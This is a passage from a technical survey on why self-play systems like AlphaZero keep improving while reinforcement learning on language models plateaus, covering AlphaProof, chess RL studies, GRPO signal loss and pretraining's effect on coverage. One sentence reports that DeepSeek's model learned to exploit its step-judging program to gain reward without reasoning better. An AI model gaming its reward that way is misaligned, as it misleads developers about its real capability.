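The gains also varied greatly between subjects. From the smallest budget to the largest, the solve rate on IMO problems rose from 45% to 73% in algebra and from 39% to 76% in number theory, but only from 11% to 20% in combinatorics. The translation model also did worst in combinatorics, where it translated 33% of test problems correctly, compared with 81% in algebra. AlphaProof may have lacked good combinatorics problems to learn from. Combinatorics may also be harder to express in Lean, since human experts failed to formalize one of the 2024 IMO's combinatorics problems on their first day of trying.

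At that olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. The two it missed were in combinatorics. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

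### Language models that learn chess

AlphaProof had learned a great deal of mathematics before its reinforcement learning began. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcement learning on models that knew much less about their subject, chess. They trained three general-purpose language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position and a list of the legal moves, and the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing one. They used no tree search.

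Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the chosen move, estimated by a separate chess network that solves 95.4% of puzzles on its own. A reasonable but imperfect move might earn 0.67. With the sparse reward, two of the three models failed to learn. The dense reward generally worked better, but the models still levelled off at about 25–30% of the test puzzles, while human experts solve 60–80%.

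Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing chess knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models ever correctly wrote out the position after a short series of legal moves. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the best were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Without the list of legal moves, training had almost no effect. Two of the models first learned to imitate about 1,000 solutions by OpenAI's o3. This made their reasoning more thorough, but one levelled off at a similar score and the other did worse than before.

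This evidence is suggestive, but each run lasted only 150 training steps and used about 56 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the early part of training that Khatri and colleagues usually left out of their fits. The position-writing test is also strict, since a model that understood the board would fail it for a small notation mistake. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess starting from random play, so reinforcement learning can supply missing knowledge, at least with search and far more practice.

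A better test is to vary how much chess a model has learned and keep everything else the same. Shen and colleagues did this with small transformers that read and wrote only chess moves. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained on puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was correct. Ten versions of a 20-million-parameter network differed in how long they had trained on human games. After reinforcement learning, their fitted plateaus ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and their prediction error on human games accounted for 90% of the variation.

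All ten cases used the same network size and recipe, so the model ceiling depends on what a network has already learned as well as on its size. The results also support Hwang and colleagues' explanation and suggest that a sparse reward can work when the model starts with enough knowledge. Shen and colleagues fitted plateaus only for this one small size because larger models would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning to level off.

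In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) gave general language models more chess knowledge before reinforcement learning. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, from one of the families that Hwang and colleagues had tested, on 120 million tokens, mostly from a chess engine's best moves and lines of play. After reinforcement learning, it outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tasks. Models that scored higher and made fewer false statements about the board before reinforcement learning also did better after it.

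These examples resemble AlphaZero's training targets, because an engine's best move is the result of a search. But another program runs that search, and it doesn't improve as the model does. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tried descriptions of the search itself, which put an engine's comparison of different lines into ordinary sentences. With the amount of text held equal, these descriptions made the model worse. Most of the words were standard phrases that the model quickly memorized, so little of the text taught it about chess.

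Models trained only on single best moves scored high, but their written reasoning often contradicted the move they chose. They seem to have recognized good moves without working them out. Training on longer lines of play gave similar scores and more consistent reasoning. Even the best model played badly in full games against o3, perhaps because its training included few opening positions.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned from explanations based on engine analysis. Its score on chess puzzles rose from near zero to 48.1%, although the puzzles differ from those in Hwang and colleagues' test. Reinforcement learning added less on hard puzzles, possibly because the explanations did not capture why the best move worked. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model's moves also plateaued,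 but reinforcement learning still made the model play fewer illegal moves and stop claiming false checkmates.

### Models that set their own problems

All of these chess models trained on fixed sets of positions. AlphaZero's opponent improves as it does, which keeps producing new positions, and several projects have tried to give language models a similar supply of new training material. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a language model plays zero-sum games against itself, and the rules determine the winner.

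Other projects replace the opponent with a model that writes problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves small programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. A computer runs the program to find the true output, and rejects programs that are unsafe or whose results vary between runs. This check prevents the model from making a wrong answer count as right, but it doesn't stop the model from choosing easy or repetitive tasks.

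*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as a system that rewards one model for writing questions that leave a second model uncertain. With no independent check on the second model's answers, R-Zero counts the most common one as correct. If six of ten answers give the same wrong number, training rewards those six and discourages the other four, including any that are right.

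*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training of this kind often stops improving and may collapse after early gains. It attributes this to questions that only seem varied. Questions may differ within a batch but repeat those of earlier rounds, or they may be worded differently but require the same reasoning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) offers the related explanation that a model eventually learns everything its questions can teach it, after which training mostly teaches it to copy its own outputs.

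The number of useful rounds is often small. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran a method called SPIF for six rounds, and the average score on four tests improved little after the third. SPIF learns by imitation, which limits its performance no matter how many rounds it runs. In *Tool-R0* (2026), a model generates tasks that require using software tools. Smaller models often stopped improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer. This suggests that the model itself limits the gains, although the results don't include a full analysis of variation between runs.

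*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes a much longer run of 200 rounds in Lean. One copy of a language model writes problems and another tries to prove them. A third, the guide, scores each new problem by how natural it is and how closely it relates to problems that remain unsolved. Without a guide, problem-writing models tend to produce needlessly complicated statements that teach the solver little. The method passed the fitted asymptote of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run in fewer than 80 rounds.

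After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the roughly 3,000 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model because it had trained on those same problems and got credit for any it solved along the way. This is similar to AlphaProof training on variants of a target, and the result doesn't show that the smaller model would do better on new problems.

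*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies when self-play between a problem writer and a prover could keep going. It treats theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. The problem writer moves at random along these links to find new theorems, and the prover trains on them. If the network is well connected and the prover generalizes as Chen and Li assume, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. They also add a measure that rewards variety, to correct for problem writers that drift towards artificial complexity.

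The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study that found two conditions for avoiding collapse. Training must filter out bad problems, and the reward must depend on something outside the model. The Lean experiment meets both, since a guide filters the problems and a proof checker judges the answers. R-Zero's majority vote does not meet the second condition. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the outside source is a search tool, which the model uses to write questions and look for answers.

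### Comparing the four features

The table compares the main systems by four features that might explain their results. A step is a move in a game, a tactic in a proof, or, for the other language models, a part of the written solution.

| System | Tree search in training | Reward for each step | Source of new tasks | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | No, only the game's result | Its own games | Random parameters |
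| Standard verifiable-reward RL | No | No | Fixed set of problems | Pretrained language model |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, −1 per tactic | Translated problems and generated variants | Pretraining and human proofs in Lean |
| Hwang and colleagues | No | Yes, the estimated chance of winning | Fixed set of puzzles | General language model |
| Shen and colleagues | No | No, only the complete solution | Fixed set of puzzles | Pretraining on human chess games |
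| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | No | Yes, a score for each move | Fixed set of positions | Language model trained on engine moves |
| *Absolute Zero* | No | No | Programs it writes | Pretrained language model |
| R-Zero | No | No | Questions it writes | Pretrained language model |
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | No | No | Problems it writes, scored by a guide | Pretrained language model |

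A reward for each step doesn't seem to determine how long a model keeps improving. Hwang and colleagues used one of the most detailed rewards, and their models levelled off early, while AlphaZero learned from results alone. AlphaProof does reward each tactic, but that reward measures only the length of successful proofs and gives no credit for progress in failed attempts. The 200 rounds in Lean show that a model can also improve for a long time without tree search.

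The starting point has the clearest effect, because Shen and colleagues varied it while keeping model size and recipe the same. The source of tasks probably matters too. AlphaZero, AlphaProof and the long Lean run all had a continuing supply of suitably difficult tasks and a reliable outside check on results. R-Zero also produces new tasks but has no outside check, so a supply of tasks may not be enough on its own.

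Except for Shen and colleagues' experiment, these comparisons change many things at once. AlphaProof combined search, pretraining and millions of problems, and its reinforcement learning used more than 30,000 times as many chip-hours as one of Hwang and colleagues' runs. That difference alone could explain why AlphaProof kept improving while that run seemed to stop. The measures of success also differ, because the long Lean run's cumulative score can never fall, whereas a pass rate can drop if the model gets worse.

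## How a single win or loss becomes a learning signal

An AlphaZero agent gets one result for a whole game, and a language model in verifiable-reward RL usually gets one score for a whole answer. Both rewards are sparse, so sparseness alone can't explain why self-play often keeps improving agents over thousands of Elo points while language models level off. The two kinds of training differ in how uncertain each result is beforehand and in how they turn that result into changes to particular moves or words.

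### Information per result

In the essay *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the efficiency of training into two factors:

bits/FLOP = samples/FLOP × bits/sample

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The first factor is small when a model has to write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a mark. The second depends on the pass rate, p, because a result that is easy to predict teaches little. A pass or fail carries at most

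H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. In supervised learning, where the model sees the correct answer, the figure is −log₂(p), which rises as the model gets worse. The last column of the table gives the share of problems on which 16 attempts would all get the same mark.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups of 16 with identical marks |
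|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 98% |

Patel argues that the pass rate should be plotted on a logarithmic scale, since going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much compute as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. On that scale, a pass or fail is informative only for a short stretch near the end of training. Low pass rates also make training erratic, because most batches contain no correct answer and the rare success causes a sudden jump.

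In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that a language model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. Ten thousand tokens of text would therefore provide about 30,000 bits, while a right-or-wrong mark on an answer of the same length provides at most one.

But the bits a model gets from reinforcement learning may be more useful than those it gets from pretraining. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with solving a given task, whereas a pass or fail is entirely about the task. It points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well, even though it gives the model a target for every token. The post calls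 its explanation speculative and includes no measurements, but Patel also accepts that bits from reinforcement learning may be more valuable.

### Groups that give no gradient

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual method of comparing answers within a group, a problem contributes no gradient if all its answers get the same mark. For G independent answers, the probability of this is

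p^G + (1 − p)^G

as *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives. With 16 answers, a pass rate of 1% gives 0.99^16, or 85%, and a pass rate of 99% gives the same figure. More than half the groups are wasted when the pass rate is below about 4% or above about 96%.

A single success is much better than none. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if k of the G answers are correct, GRPO weights the update by

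√(k(G − k)) / G

which is 0.5 for an even split of 16 answers and 0.24 for one success. The rare correct answer thus gets about half the maximum weight.

Larger groups may not help, because they leave room for fewer problems in each batch. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 with the total number of answers fixed, and the fitted curves hardly changed. This is probably because regrouping answers doesn't produce more correct ones. At a 1% pass rate, a batch of 768 answers contains about eight correct ones. Groups of 8 would give about 7.4 useful problems per batch, and groups of 32 about 6.6.

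### Equal opponents and fixed problems

Self-play avoids a shortage of successes from the start, because even two players that move at random produce a winner. As Jang told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, AlphaGo never had to get from a zero success rate to a positive one. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the agent's chance of winning stays near one half.

An opponent that never improved would soon stop being useful for training. Once an agent was 800 Elo points ahead, it would win 99% of its games, and each result would carry only 0.08 bits of information. In Hex on a 9×9 board, perfect play is almost 1,900 Elo points above random play, so an agent that trained only against a random player would learn little from its games long before it played perfectly.

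Even games against an equal opponent stop providing information as both players approach perfect play. In Hex, Black wins every game between perfect players. If they alternate colors, each still wins half its games, but the colors alone predict the result, so the players have nothing left to learn from ordinary games.

A fixed problem set is more like the frozen opponent. The model learns to always solve problems it used to solve sometimes, but it may never solve others. This may not show in the average pass rate, because a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% but gets no gradient from any of them.

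*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured how often the learning signal was lost in a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per problem. In 59% of the 16,882 training steps, all the answers got the same mark. This share rose only from 54% early in the run to 62% late, so most of the waste came from problems that were unsuitable from the start, and little from the model's progress.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that saved copies of models tended to perform worse when they failed every attempt at a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. A weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so this doesn't show that the missing gradients caused the worse performance.

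### Credit for a single move

The result of a game doesn't show which moves mattered. Jang illustrates this with two evenly matched Go players, A and B, who play 100 games of 300 moves each. A wins 51. If the extra win came from one unusually good move and both players otherwise played as usual, only one of the 30,000 moves is worth learning from. Training A to imitate its play in the games it won would reinforce that move along with thousands of others, including mistakes that happened not to lose the game.

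The score is also weak evidence that A improved. Equal players would finish with an uneven score in 92% of such matches. A win rate of 51% would be two standard errors above 50% only after about 10,000 games. Jang does not claim that learning from results is impossible. Over millions of games the useful moves add up, provided that training can cancel out the effect of the other moves.

A move's credit is usually the actual result minus the result the player could have expected. This difference is called the move's advantage, and it is positive only if the move led to a better result than expected. Language-model training uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question as the expected result, but Khatri and colleagues give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake as well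 as the correction.

AlphaZero's tree search gives it a target for every move played, whoever wins, so a 300-move game provides 300 targets. Each target assigns a probability to every legal move, which is more informative than naming only the best one. Jang tried taking positions from old games, ignoring the recorded moves and results, and searching them again with the current network. This worked moderately well, although it wasted effort on positions that the current program would never reach.

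The search's only outside information is the rules of the game and the results of earlier games. In its smaller run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, whose results could carry at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The search used large amounts of compute to turn the rules and those results into far more training targets. Counting bits per result therefore underestimates how much an agent can learn when it has a good way to work out what the rules and results imply.

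The search still depends on good estimates of who is winning. Jang says that about 50,000 random games of 9×9 Go are enough to learn fairly good estimates. In seven-heap Nim the estimates stayed poor, and playing equal opponents and searching before every move did not make up for that.

Where search is impractical, another program can provide the better moves. Jang gives the example of the video game StarCraft, where developers can train one agent by ordinary reinforcement learning to beat a fixed opponent, then train the main agent to imitate the first agent's choices. This still gives the main agent a target for every move, but developers have to train the first agent beforehand.

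### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

The company DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's method to language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, which served as the moves. A value model, trained in advance to estimate whether a partial answer would succeed, guided a tree search for solutions. The researchers then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

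The search improved answers when it used the value model trained in advance, but repeating the cycle did not keep improving the models. DeepSeek blames the enormous number of possible continuations. Its researchers limited how far the search could extend each position, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step. They add that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

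The number of continuations can't be the whole explanation, because Go is also far too large to search completely. Jang points to the rule for choosing which move to explore, which relies on counting repeated visits to the same moves. That is practical with a few hundred legal moves. A language model can phrase its next step in so many ways that it will probably never write the same one twice, so the counts don't accumulate. Jang also worries that the search would favor steps that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem. Still, Jang expects researchers to return to some form of forward search, and thinks mathematics suits it better than, say, a business negotiation.

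A separate experiment by DeepSeek shows how hard it is to estimate values. DeepSeek compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a value model to score partial answers. A setting called λ determines how much PPO relies on those scores. On mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, a common choice, but nearly as well when λ was 1.0.

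With λ at 0.95, the final mark has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, in the credit for a token 100 places before the end, and the value model's estimates supply almost all the rest. With λ at 1.0, the mark counts fully for every token. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on the value model. DeepSeek explains that a partial answer is a poor guide to the final one because a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. Go differs because a stone stays where a player put it unless the opponent captures it.

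Instead of using a value model, a search can complete the answer many times from each step and count the successes, but this is expensive. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), one such search on a single mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. At that price, searching once on each of the 53,000 problems that Khatri and colleagues used would cost about $5.3 million. The search in the paper also kept abandoning steps it had rated highly.

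*DeepSearch* (2025) returned to tree search in training and avoided having to define a reasoning step by cutting answers into pieces of 256 tokens. An answer of 16,384 tokens is then at most 64 moves long, shorter than most games of Go. Longer pieces gave the search fewer alternatives and made it less likely to find a correct solution. Training lasted only 100 steps, too few to show whether search and learning can keep improving each other as they do in AlphaZero. AlphaProof came closer to this mutual improvement, but it worked in Lean, where steps are well defined and each one is checked.

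### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

A developer can keep pass rates in a useful range without an opponent. According to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), developers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never completes. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping nearly solved problems raised the fitted plateau, A, as did leaving groups of attempts with identical marks out of the loss calculation.

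Filtering can't help once few useful problems are left, so Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated new ones in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 programs that each produce an unlimited supply of one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. When a model gets 90% of the problems right at the current hardest level, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest.

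Researchers compared adjusting the difficulty during training with using a fixed range by training a 7B model to sort lists. With only the two easiest levels, the share of useful problems eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels from 0 to 100, some problems remained useful, but so few that the model learned slowly. Adjusting the difficulty kept the share highest. It performed as well as or better than a fixed range chosen to match the test's difficulty, which a developer wouldn't normally know in advance.

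The variety of training problems mattered as well as their difficulty. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem, those trained on more kinds did better on 50 kinds they had never seen. A single program can generate endless sorting problems, but a model that practices only sorting learns little that helps with other kinds of problem. Chess and Go agents don't need this variety, because they are tested on the same game they train on.

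The most direct evidence about plateaus comes from the model ProRL-1.5B-v2. Its developers had trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, until it almost stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six tests by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead on Zeng and colleagues' adjustable problems raised the average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours.

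Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, restarted the same model with a different kind of problem. They found that only about 25% of the problems in its old training set still produced both right and wrong answers in 16 attempts. They had GPT-5 remove key steps from textbook passages, solutions and proofs and write plausible wrong alternatives, which turned the texts into more than 700,000 multiple-choice questions. About 70% of these were useful to the model. After another 1,100 GPU-hours of training that included the new questions, its science scores had risen by 3.48 points, compared with 0.13 points when it trained on the old problems alone.

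A stronger 4B model stopped improving much sooner, after about 300 steps on the old problems. Further training on the same problems lowered its average score by 0.79 points, while adding the new questions raised it by 2.27 points.

The multiple-choice format probably helped keep the pass rate above zero. With nine options, a random guess succeeds 11% of the time, and all 16 guesses in a group would be wrong only 15% of the time. But training also rewards lucky guesses.

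A model may still have something to learn from a problem it nearly always solves, and some developers have found ways to reuse such problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains a model to recover from the beginning of one of its own rare wrong answers. This makes the problem harder again, and a 1.5B model trained this way improved consistently. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also turns solved problems into new prompts, and adds more as training continues. By step 80, the model had fully learned another 443 problems, and its score on AIME 2025 had risen from 22% to 33%.

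### Rewards for partial success

Another option is to reward answers that are close to correct. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a small model was trained to sort words into categories. When only an exact match counted, its average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts. When the reward measured how similar its answer was in meaning to a larger model's, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. A graded reward can therefore get learning started, but the two rewards use different scales, so the result doesn't show how many exact answers the model learned to give.

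Rewarding separate reasoning steps could also help assign credit. DeepSeek tried this and found it hard to define a step, or to judge automatically whether one was correct. The model also learned to exploit the program that judged the steps, gaining reward without reasoning better. In games, the rules define each move and the final result eventually corrects bad estimates. A written argument has no equivalent unless a proof checker or program tests can supply one.

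### Exhausted problems and exhausted models

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, interprets plateaus differently. It says that a run that levels off at a reasonable score has usually reinforced nearly all the success the base model could produce, and that further changes mostly add noise. The guide suggests checking whether the answers within each group still vary. If the groups become unanimous early, the learning signal has disappeared. If they still vary while the average stays flat, the model has reached its ceiling.

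The same check can help show whether new problems are worth trying. When the answers in most groups are all right or all wrong, the problem set gives the model little to learn from, whatever the model's potential. When groups still vary but training no longer raises the pass rate, the cause is more likely to be the model or the recipe. It is also useful to count the all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because all-right groups are a reason to try harder problems, while all-wrong groups are a reason to try easier ones or a better starting model.

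By this test, the plateau in the sorting experiment came from the problems, since the share of useful ones fell to zero. The same is probably true of the 4B model, and of ProRL-1.5B-v2, because two teams restarted it with different new problems. None of these models had reached its model ceiling, but they may have been close to it, since the new gains were only a few percentage points.

The plateau of 0.61 that Khatri and colleagues measured is harder to attribute to the problems. Their recipe already left out unanimous groups and retired easy problems, and a larger model reached 0.71 on the same set. But the larger model may have learned from problems that the 8B model always failed, so the 8B model may still have run out of useful problems. Continuing the 8B run on new problems chosen for its current ability would show how much of the plateau came from the old ones.

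## What a pretrained start changes

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from problems it can sometimes solve, and what it knows beforehand largely determines which problems those are. AlphaZero started with no knowledge of its games and still became superhuman. A reasoning model starts with skills learned from text, which make its first successes possible but may also limit which solutions it ever tries.

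### Human games and random starts in Go

Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero to imitate human moves from an online Go server, so that they could measure the effect of leaving human games out of AlphaGo Zero's training. The imitator was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the imitator's plateau at about 3,500 Elo and the self-play network about 500 points higher. The imitator remained better at predicting human moves, so the self-play network had become stronger partly by playing differently from people. The self-play network rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that had been unknown. It learned ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

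However, the imitator never played against itself. Its plateau shows where copying people levels off, but it is little evidence of how much self-play could have improved the same network after that point.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it was first trained on human games but used AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, a gap of about 360 Elo points. But Master also kept hand-designed inputs and quick simulated games from AlphaGo Lee, and either could have made it weaker. If Master had a smaller network or trained for less time than AlphaGo Zero, that could also explain part of the gap. AlphaGo Lee's defeat is weaker evidence about the effect of a human start, because its network design was also older.

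These results show that a Go program doesn't need human games, but they don't show that starting from human games lowers its final strength. A direct test would run self-play from scratch and from a network trained on human games, with the same architecture, inputs and compute. If both runs levelled off at the same strength, starting from human games would only have saved some early training.

Language models can't easily be trained by reinforcement learning from a random start, as AlphaGo Zero was, because random tokens almost never produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues call the pretrained start a double-edged sword. Pretraining leads the model to sensible answers that sometimes earn a reward, but most answers that differ greatly from the pretrained model's usual ones are nonsense, so training discourages them.

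### Higher pass rates and lower coverage

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. In one experiment, they trained a 7B model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows its pass rate and its coverage, measured by pass@256.

| Training steps | Pass rate, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass rate, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
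|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Suppose a base model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its pass rate is 11%, but with 256 attempts per problem it solves almost all of them at least once. If training raises the 20% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero, the pass rate rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

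The same pattern appeared in larger models, in programming and in problems that include images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about nine percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved only one that its base model had missed.

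The base models' successes seem to come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. They also found that a base model gave fairly high probability to its trained version's answers, but they tested this on only two problems.

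The fall in coverage may depend on the training recipe. The 450 steps went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times, so repetition could have contributed, although coverage fell on the training problems as well as the new ones. Using 32 answers per problem instead of 8 preserved slightly more coverage. Making the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

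Even if the base model's coverage is an upper limit, these models were far below it. After 450 steps, the pass rate on new problems was 28%, while the base model had solved 69% of them at least once. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and the gap was more than 40 percentage points with every one.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) is more optimistic, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Longer training may partly explain this, but the choice of task also matters. Like *ProRL*, Cheng and colleagues find that large gains in coverage generally appear on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds.

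Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with models whose entire pretraining they controlled. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely excluded lucky guesses.

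On problems of the original length, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate but not pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

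This explains why coverage doesn't improve on tests that a base model has nearly mastered. It doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because coverage fell even though their base model had room to improve, having failed to solve 31% of the new competition problems in 256 attempts. Competition problems may need ideas that a model can't build from the steps it has already learned, whereas a longer arithmetic problem needs more of the same steps.

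In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting, such as a zoo or a school. Half the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. When it made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations, although pretraining had shown them only two-operation problems in that setting. These models needed a little prior knowledge of the setting, which they couldn't acquire from the reward alone. Each reinforcement learning run used only 200,000 samples, so the threshold might have been lower with much longer training.

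### Fewer routes, including some unseen before

Cheng and colleagues examined the solutions as well as the scores. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, drawn from six tests, from Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Another language model described the main strategy, or route, in each answer, then grouped the descriptions by route without seeing which model had produced each one. An algebraic solution and an exhaustive search count as different routes, but the same method done by hand and in code counts as one.

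The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming task was to find the two closest values in a list that were at least a given number of positions apart. The base model used three routes, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 answers.

In 487 of its 3,840 answers (12.7%), the trained model also followed a route absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Another programming question involved finding places where two patterns occurred close together. All 16 base answers compared the positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search.

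A sample of 16 answers can easily miss a route. If the base model uses a route 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in 16 answers, and at 1% the chance is 85%. A second set of 16 base answers would therefore also include some routes absent from the first, and only a share of new routes above that level would show the effect of training. The 12.7% also includes wrong answers, since a route doesn't have to succeed to count. The question about patterns is stronger evidence, because the base model probably used binary search less than 17% of the time and the trained model used it in 69% of its answers, though this doesn't show that the base model would never have used binary search.

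Cheng and colleagues also measured coverage with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The table compares the base model with the version trained only on mathematics.

| Test | Pass rate, base | Pass rate, trained | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
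| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Several of the differences in coverage mean little. Each AIME test has 30 problems, and the fall in one year and the rise in the next are each only two problems. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing would find the right answer to about 99% of them within 16 attempts.

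The result on BoxNet, a planning task, is harder to dismiss because the base model rarely succeeded on it and neither version's training included it. The trained model solved as many problems with 64 attempts as the base model did with 1,024. A copy trained on mathematics and programming solved 67% of the problems with 1,024 attempts. Coverage also rose in Gemma-3-12B, from 16% to 30%, even though its pass rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

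With enough attempts, the base model might also have reached 51% on BoxNet. Going from 256 to 1,024 attempts per problem raised its coverage by about four percentage points. If each further fourfold increase added as much, it would need roughly 400,000 attempts per problem to reach 51%. For anyone who can't run that many attempts, the training made new problems solvable, whether or not the base model could eventually have solved them.

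### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain how coverage can move in either direction, Cheng and colleagues describe a simplified model of reasoning with two stages. For a problem x, the model first chooses a strategy z from a fixed list and then writes an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Reinforcement learning favors the strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems with similar features. Let S be the set of strategies that training favors most for a new problem, and M the set that would actually solve it. If the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, its chance of success after long training approaches

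R = P₀(S ∩ M) / P₀(S)

where P₀ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in the set. Training removes the strategies outside S and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged.

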